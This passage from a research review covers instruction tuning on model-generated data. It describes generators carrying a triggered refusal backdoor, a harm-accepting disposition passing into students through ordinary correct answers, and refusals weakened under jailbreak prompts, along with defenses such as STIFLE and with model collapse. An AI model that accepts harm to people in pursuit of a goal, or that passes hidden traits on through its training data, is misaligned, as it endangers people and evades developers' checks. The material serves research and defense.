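The students scored well below their generators, which reached 95.2 percent on letter counting and an R² of 0.92 on the random network. Only the letter-counting student learned from text alone, as in ordinary instruction tuning. When the researchers tried using text for the random network, the student learned the format of the answers but not how to predict them.

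*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied generators with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In this case, the behavior was refusal. Students trained on the generators' text inherited little of the backdoor, while students trained on the generators' output probabilities could inherit much more. A rare, conditional behavior therefore seems less likely to pass through text than a broad tendency.

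### Traits in ordinary correct answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied training on correct answers to science and reasoning questions, which is more realistic than training on random numbers. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the generator could answer correctly. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

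The students then faced decisions in which pursuing a business goal risked harming people. The table shows how often they chose the safer option. The last column gives the gap after the researchers left out the "divergence tokens," the roughly 2 percent of positions where the two generators would have chosen different tokens.

| Student | Harm-avoiding generator | Harm-accepting generator | Gap in points | Gap without divergence tokens |
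|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 | 9.5 |

The gap is almost as large for IBM's Granite as for the Qwen student. A third student, Ministral 8B, also shifted in the expected directions, although it had shown almost no effect in van der Weijden and colleagues' number experiment. All three students also improved on academic questions, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have considered the training a success.

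These results are consistent with the idea that number lists transmit traits only between copies of the same model. An explanation of a physics problem is meaningful to any model, and its wording may reflect a general attitude that other models share. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a LessWrong post, likewise reports that normal-looking text transmitted positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City between model families.

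Data from different generators can also remain easy to tell apart after filtering. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examined agents' records after a filter had removed explicit signs of an unsafe trait. The generator with the trait wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, while the base model's plans were about 65 words long, and a simple word-count classifier could separate the two perfectly. A student trained on such records may be copying a visible style of work.

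The effect Tang and Yen reported was weaker when Mistral Small 3.2 was the generator, and the Granite students hardly differed. It also concerned a particular kind of decision, and the students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

### Countermeasures

Developers who know which trait to look for can leave divergence tokens out of the training loss, remove the steering vector, or add the prompt that produces the trait to the training examples, so that the student connects the trait with the prompt. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, point out that a developer usually doesn't know the trait in advance. Their method, STIFLE, looks for it by comparing what a student learns from different tasks.

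The generator writes data for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers train a separate copy of the student on each. A hidden trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while a skill such as coding should change some copies much more than others. STIFLE looks for a direction of change with a high average and a low variance:

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the parameters, and $S$ measures how the changes vary between tasks. Suppose three copies move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 5, 2 and 2 along the direction for coding. Coding has a higher average than the trait (3 against 1), but also a higher variance (2 against about 0.0067). Dividing each average by its variance gives 1.5 for coding and 150 for the trait.

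Researchers can then amplify the direction they have found until the model mentions the trait in unrelated answers. Once they know what the trait is, they can remove it. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the method identified animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill. Animal preferences are easy to recognize, however, and the method returns a direction even when there is no trait. It would also miss a trait that some tasks pass on much more strongly than others.

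Rewriting the data is simpler but unreliable. Paraphrasing can destroy the signal in some subliminal data sets, but when Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the science answers, the students still differed. Preference tuning after training made the students more careful about harm, but the student of the harm-accepting generator was still less careful than an equally tuned student of the original Qwen3-32B.

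### Is a generator from the same family riskier?

A student may learn more easily from a generator in its own model family, but it may also pick up the generator's hidden traits more readily. The evidence for easier learning is mixed, as the multilingual experiments showed.

The evidence for the risk is stronger, but only for models that share a starting point, such as Gemma-2-2b-it and its own base model. That pairing worked well in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and it is close to the situation the theorem describes. Two models with the same brand name may have much less in common. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in size and generation, so they can't have started from the same parameters, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

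The experiments show almost no added risk when the student and generator are this distantly related. Tang and Yen's gap was only four points larger for the Qwen student than for Granite, and a single pair of students can't show whether model family was the reason. With the Mistral generator, Ministral followed the expected pattern more closely than the other two students, but the differences were small.

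Choosing an unrelated generator is therefore a reasonable precaution against signals like those in the number lists, especially for developers who train with LoRA. It isn't enough to keep out a disposition that shows in ordinary answers. To look for such a disposition, a developer could train two students on different generators' answers to the same questions and compare their decisions in situations the training data didn't cover.

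## Does training on generated data narrow or degrade a model?

A student model can inherit its generator's limits as well as its habits. If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, errors can build up from round to round, which researchers call model collapse. Instruction tuning usually uses one round of data from a fixed generator, so it doesn't create this loop by itself. Even one round can change how well a student predicts human writing and how readily it answers harmful requests. However, in one study that compared human and generated data at equal cost, generated data did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000.

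### How a repeated loop loses information

Suppose a researcher draws 100 values from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The researcher then draws 100 new values from the fitted distribution, discards the old ones and repeats the process.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is 1 percent too low on average. After $t$ rounds the expected variance is

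$$E[\hat\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^t$$

The average variance is 0.99 after one round, 0.90 after 10 and 0.37 after 100. The median after 100 rounds is only about 0.13. The average is higher because the variance happens to stay high in a few runs.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias in each estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that with a fixed sample size the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Rare events disappear first. For example, a word that makes up one in 1,000 words of a text has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 words. If it is absent, a model that only copies the frequencies in that sample will never produce it.

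The researchers also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had tails of different colors. But when the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the original text into each round's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

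Even without the original text, the models eventually stopped getting worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of this experiment, perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell and leveled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

### Keeping the original data

In many model collapse experiments, researchers throw away the old data after every round, which developers have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. They then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The table shows the models' loss on test stories,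 where lower is better.

| Model | Sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, data added | Fourth model, data replaced | Tenth model, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9M) | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2 (9M) | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 (126M) | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

Replacing the data made every model worse, while adding to it made every model slightly better. Replacement did much more damage at the lower temperature. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text by searching for the most probable continuation, which is even less random, so their method may also have sped up the collapse.

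Adding data also gives later models more to train on. To check whether this explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with a collection of new ones that grew at the same pace. The fourth GPT-2 model's loss was 2.18, so a larger data set slowed the damage but didn't stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so a fixed source of data, rather than human authorship, protected the later models.

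The researchers also proved a limit on the damage in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model's expected error is $E$, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$\text{data replaced: } nE \qquad\qquad \text{data added: } E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E$$

After 10 rounds, the error is 10 times the first model's if new data replaces the old, but only 1.55 times if new data is added to the old. If data is added, the error never exceeds 1.64 times the first model's. The newest data in round $n$ is then only $1/n$ of the total, so its noise adds only $1/n^2$ as much to the squared error as it would if it replaced the old data.

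*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated generated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, the models got slowly worse even when the researchers kept all the data, and details such as glasses became rarer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes collapse as a gradual loss of information about the real data, and cites work showing that regularly adding new real data prevents it.

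Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because they count only errors that keep growing.

### Why one round of instruction tuning is different

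In ordinary instruction tuning, the generator isn't trained on its students' output, so its errors can't build up. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model that learns only from stable sources does not collapse, even if all its training data is generated. The student also starts from a base model trained on a huge amount of human text, and developers usually filter the generated examples.

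Random sampling has little effect in a single round of training, especially with tens of thousands of examples. The larger risk is that the generator's writing is already narrow, since instruction-tuned models produce less varied text than base models. Repeated training on generated data becomes a concern again if developers use each student to generate the next one's data.

Using several different models may slow the degradation in such a loop, but the benefit takes several rounds to appear. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round they pooled what the copies had written and divided it among them again. A single model did best on average over the first two or three rounds, because it was trained on all the text. Over ten rounds,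 four copies did best. These results give no reason to expect a benefit from using several generators in one round of tuning, although the copies differed much less than generators from different companies would.

### One generator, four generators or people

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, which appeared in a 2026 conference collection, tested a single round directly. They started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with answers written by people, and kept a tenth of it for testing. For the rest, they prepared three kinds of answers:

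- the original human answers
- answers from one Llama 3.1 model
- answers from four models of similar size, each of which answered a quarter of the questions

The generators were small (7 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion) and large, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, both already instruction-tuned. The table shows the results for the smaller student. Variety is scored out of 100, and a higher score means that words and phrases are repeated less often.

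| Training data | Perplexity on human answers | Variety within a response | Variety across responses | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 0.258 |
| One generator | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 | 0.193 |
| Four generators | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 0.159 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 | −0.013 |

The clearest effect is on how well the student predicts human writing, which got worse after training on answers from one generator and improved after training on answers from four. For the 70-billion-parameter student, perplexity started at 5.94 and fell to between 4.42 and 5.11 with four generators. With one generator, it rose to 6.88 if the generator was small and hardly changed if it was medium or large. Human answers worked best for both students, partly because the test answers came from the same collection as the human training answers.

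The evidence on variety is weaker. Within single responses, training on data from four generators gave slightly more variety than training on data from one, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of four comparisons. A narrowing of the model's range should show up across responses, and there the order was reversed for the smaller student, with training on human answers giving the least variety. That measure used only 100 responses, so the small differences may be due to chance. The range of meaning across responses didn't differ significantly between the kinds of training data.

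The design also makes it hard to attribute the results to the number of generators. The single generator was always a Llama 3.1 model, and for the results in the table it was the student itself. That student was trained on its own answers, as in one round of the collapse loop, while in the four-generator version three-quarters of the answers came from other models. One such round clearly hurt the 8-billion-parameter student's fit to human text but not the 70-billion-parameter student's. To separate the effect of the number of generators from the effect of which models were used, the researchers would have to train students on each of the four models' answers alone.

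### Refusals and self-preference

Schaffelder and Gatt also gave the students harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak prompt. An LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rated how harmful the responses were. The table shows the share of responses it rated 4 or 5 out of 5 when the request came with a jailbreak prompt.

| Student | Size of generators | No further training | One generator | Four generators | Human answers |
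|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Small | 38.0% | 66.3% | 59.4% | 54.5% |
| 70B | Small | 14.1% | 64.1% | 39.6% | 48.4% |
| 70B | Medium | 14.1% | 21.9% | 28.8% | 48.4% |
| 70B | Large | 14.1% | 30.1% | 50.8% | 48.4% |

All of the training data weakened the students' refusals, although it was ordinary questions and answers. Using four generators instead of one did less damage when the generators were small, but more when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that data from several large models contains conflicting lessons about safety, but they didn't test this. One permissive model among the four could have the same effect.

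Without a jailbreak, training on human answers raised the share of harmful responses from 1 to 47 percent for the smaller student and from 5 to 24 percent for the larger one, while students trained on generated answers stayed between 2 and 8 percent. The students trained on human answers also wrote much worse responses. One answered a question about stealing from an office with 52 nearly identical suggestions. A student trained on generated answers may be more dangerous when it does comply with a harmful request, because its advice is more usable.

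The last test was whether a student used as a judge favors its original model's writing. Each student compared pairs of news summaries by several models and by people. A self-preference of zero in the earlier table means the judge favored its original model's summaries no more than the other models'. All the training reduced this bias, and human answers reduced it most. However, the smaller student trained on human answers chose every source's summaries between 49 and 51 percent of the time, as a random judge would, so the training may have removed its ability to judge along with its bias. The larger student kept a self-preference of 0.060 after training on human answers and still chose the human summaries only 10 percent of the time.

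### Replacing human examples or adding to them

Developers often have some human data and must decide whether to add generated examples. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested such mixtures with GPT-4o as the generator and student models of 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained the students either to answer questions about long texts or to finish short stories, then measured the students' loss on human-written test examples.

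To change how varied the data was, they made seven versions of it for each task. They replaced some of the new questions with paraphrases of others, and for the stories they gave GPT-4o between 20 and 10,000 topics to draw on. More varied data generally led to a lower loss, but even the most varied generated data was worse than the same amount of human data. GPT-4o's stories could be more varied than the human ones and still be worse for training, probably because they differed in other ways, such as length.

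The effect of mixing depended on whether the generated examples replaced human ones:

- **Replacing human examples.** With about 20,000 examples in total, replacing even 10 percent of the human ones raised the loss, and replacing more raised it further.
- **Adding to a small human set.** The researchers started with about 2,000 human examples and added generated ones. Generated questions generally helped, though the 1-billion-parameter student got worse when they made up about 80 percent of the data, and the 8-billion one showed signs of overfitting. Generated stories made the students steadily worse.

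Generated data can therefore help when human data is scarce and the generator imitates it closely. But loss on human text measures how closely a student matches human writing, including bad writing, so a student could give clearer answers than the human writers and still have a higher loss.

### What the same money buys

Human and generated examples also cost very different amounts. *Human or Synthetic?* compares them at equal cost and measures how often a judge prefers the student's responses. Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarizing Reddit posts. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT wrote all the generated conversations and posts, and two candidate responses to each. Qwen3-32B chose the better response by a majority of 32 votes.

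The students went through SFT on the chosen responses and then preference tuning on the pairs, so the results don't apply to SFT alone. The human data also consisted of preference pairs. Its price of $1.30 per example is estimated from what an earlier project paid annotators. For the helpfulness task, $400 buys 307 human examples at that price, or about 39,000 generated ones.

Students trained on generated data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending on helpfulness and the first $100 on summarization. After that, their win rates leveled off or fell. Human data improved the students little at these budgets and became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 examples. On helpfulness, it then beat the best result from generated data for the Llama and Qwen students but not for the Olmo student. On summarization, it never matched generated data. The Llama student's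 best win rate was 59 percent with human data and 72 percent with generated data.

A small amount of human data could do harm. Training on 230 human examples cut the Qwen base model's win rate in summarization comparisons from 41 percent to 20 percent, and the model needed about 6,000 examples to recover. The source of the human data also mattered. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences data set, whose creators inferred preferences from Reddit votes, left every student worse at helpfulness than its base model, while training on preferences from annotators with clear instructions produced steady gains.

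When Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and generated data, nearly all the mixtures did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and some did worse than either. They spent $13,000 on each mixture, with 95 to 99 percent going to human data. Generated examples are so cheap that they still outnumbered the human ones in every mixture except the summarization mixture with 99 percent spent on human data. On summarization, the Llama student trained on these mixtures scored between 52 and 56 percent. Even the mixture with the least generated data had about 6,700 generated summaries, more than $100 would buy, and $100 worth alone had produced most of the gain. The human examples seem to have canceled part of that gain.

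All these results rely on an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b. It agreed with a second judge on 84 percent of helpfulness comparisons but only 66 percent of summarization comparisons, so the summarization results are less certain. A preference for long answers is unlikely to explain the advantage of generated data, since students trained on it wrote much shorter responses. The judge could still favor the style of other language models. This may partly explain why generated data does so well here and so badly in Zhu and colleagues' study, which scores students on their fit to human text.

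### Does the plateau come from the single generator?

Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the gains leveled off because every example came from one small generator and one labeling model, so more examples added little new information. They didn't vary either model, so the experiment can't confirm this.

Some of their results do suggest that the generated data was the limiting factor. On helpfulness, the Llama and Qwen students did better with $13,000 of human data than with any amount of generated data, so neither the students nor the evaluation had reached a limit. The generator also tended to reuse a few templates whatever persona it received, and many of its helpfulness conversations were so alike that the researchers had to remove them. Choosing the better of two responses can't produce an answer that the generator is unable to write.

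Training too long on the same kind of data may explain the declines. The Olmo student's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. These changes look more like damage from training than a lack of new information.

A better generator might raise the plateau. The generator used here had been through SFT but not the later stages of post-training. Ichinose and colleagues found, with another small model, that students trained on data from the fully trained version were much better than those trained on data from the SFT-only version.

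Testing this would add little to the cost of the data. The helpfulness data cost $1,068, of which only about $16 went to generation and the rest to the 32 votes on each pair. A generator that cost ten times as much per token would raise the total by about 13 percent, if its responses were equally long. If the plateau rose with a new generator and the same labeling model, the original generator was at least partly responsible for it. If the plateau didn't move, the labels or the training method would be the more likely cause.
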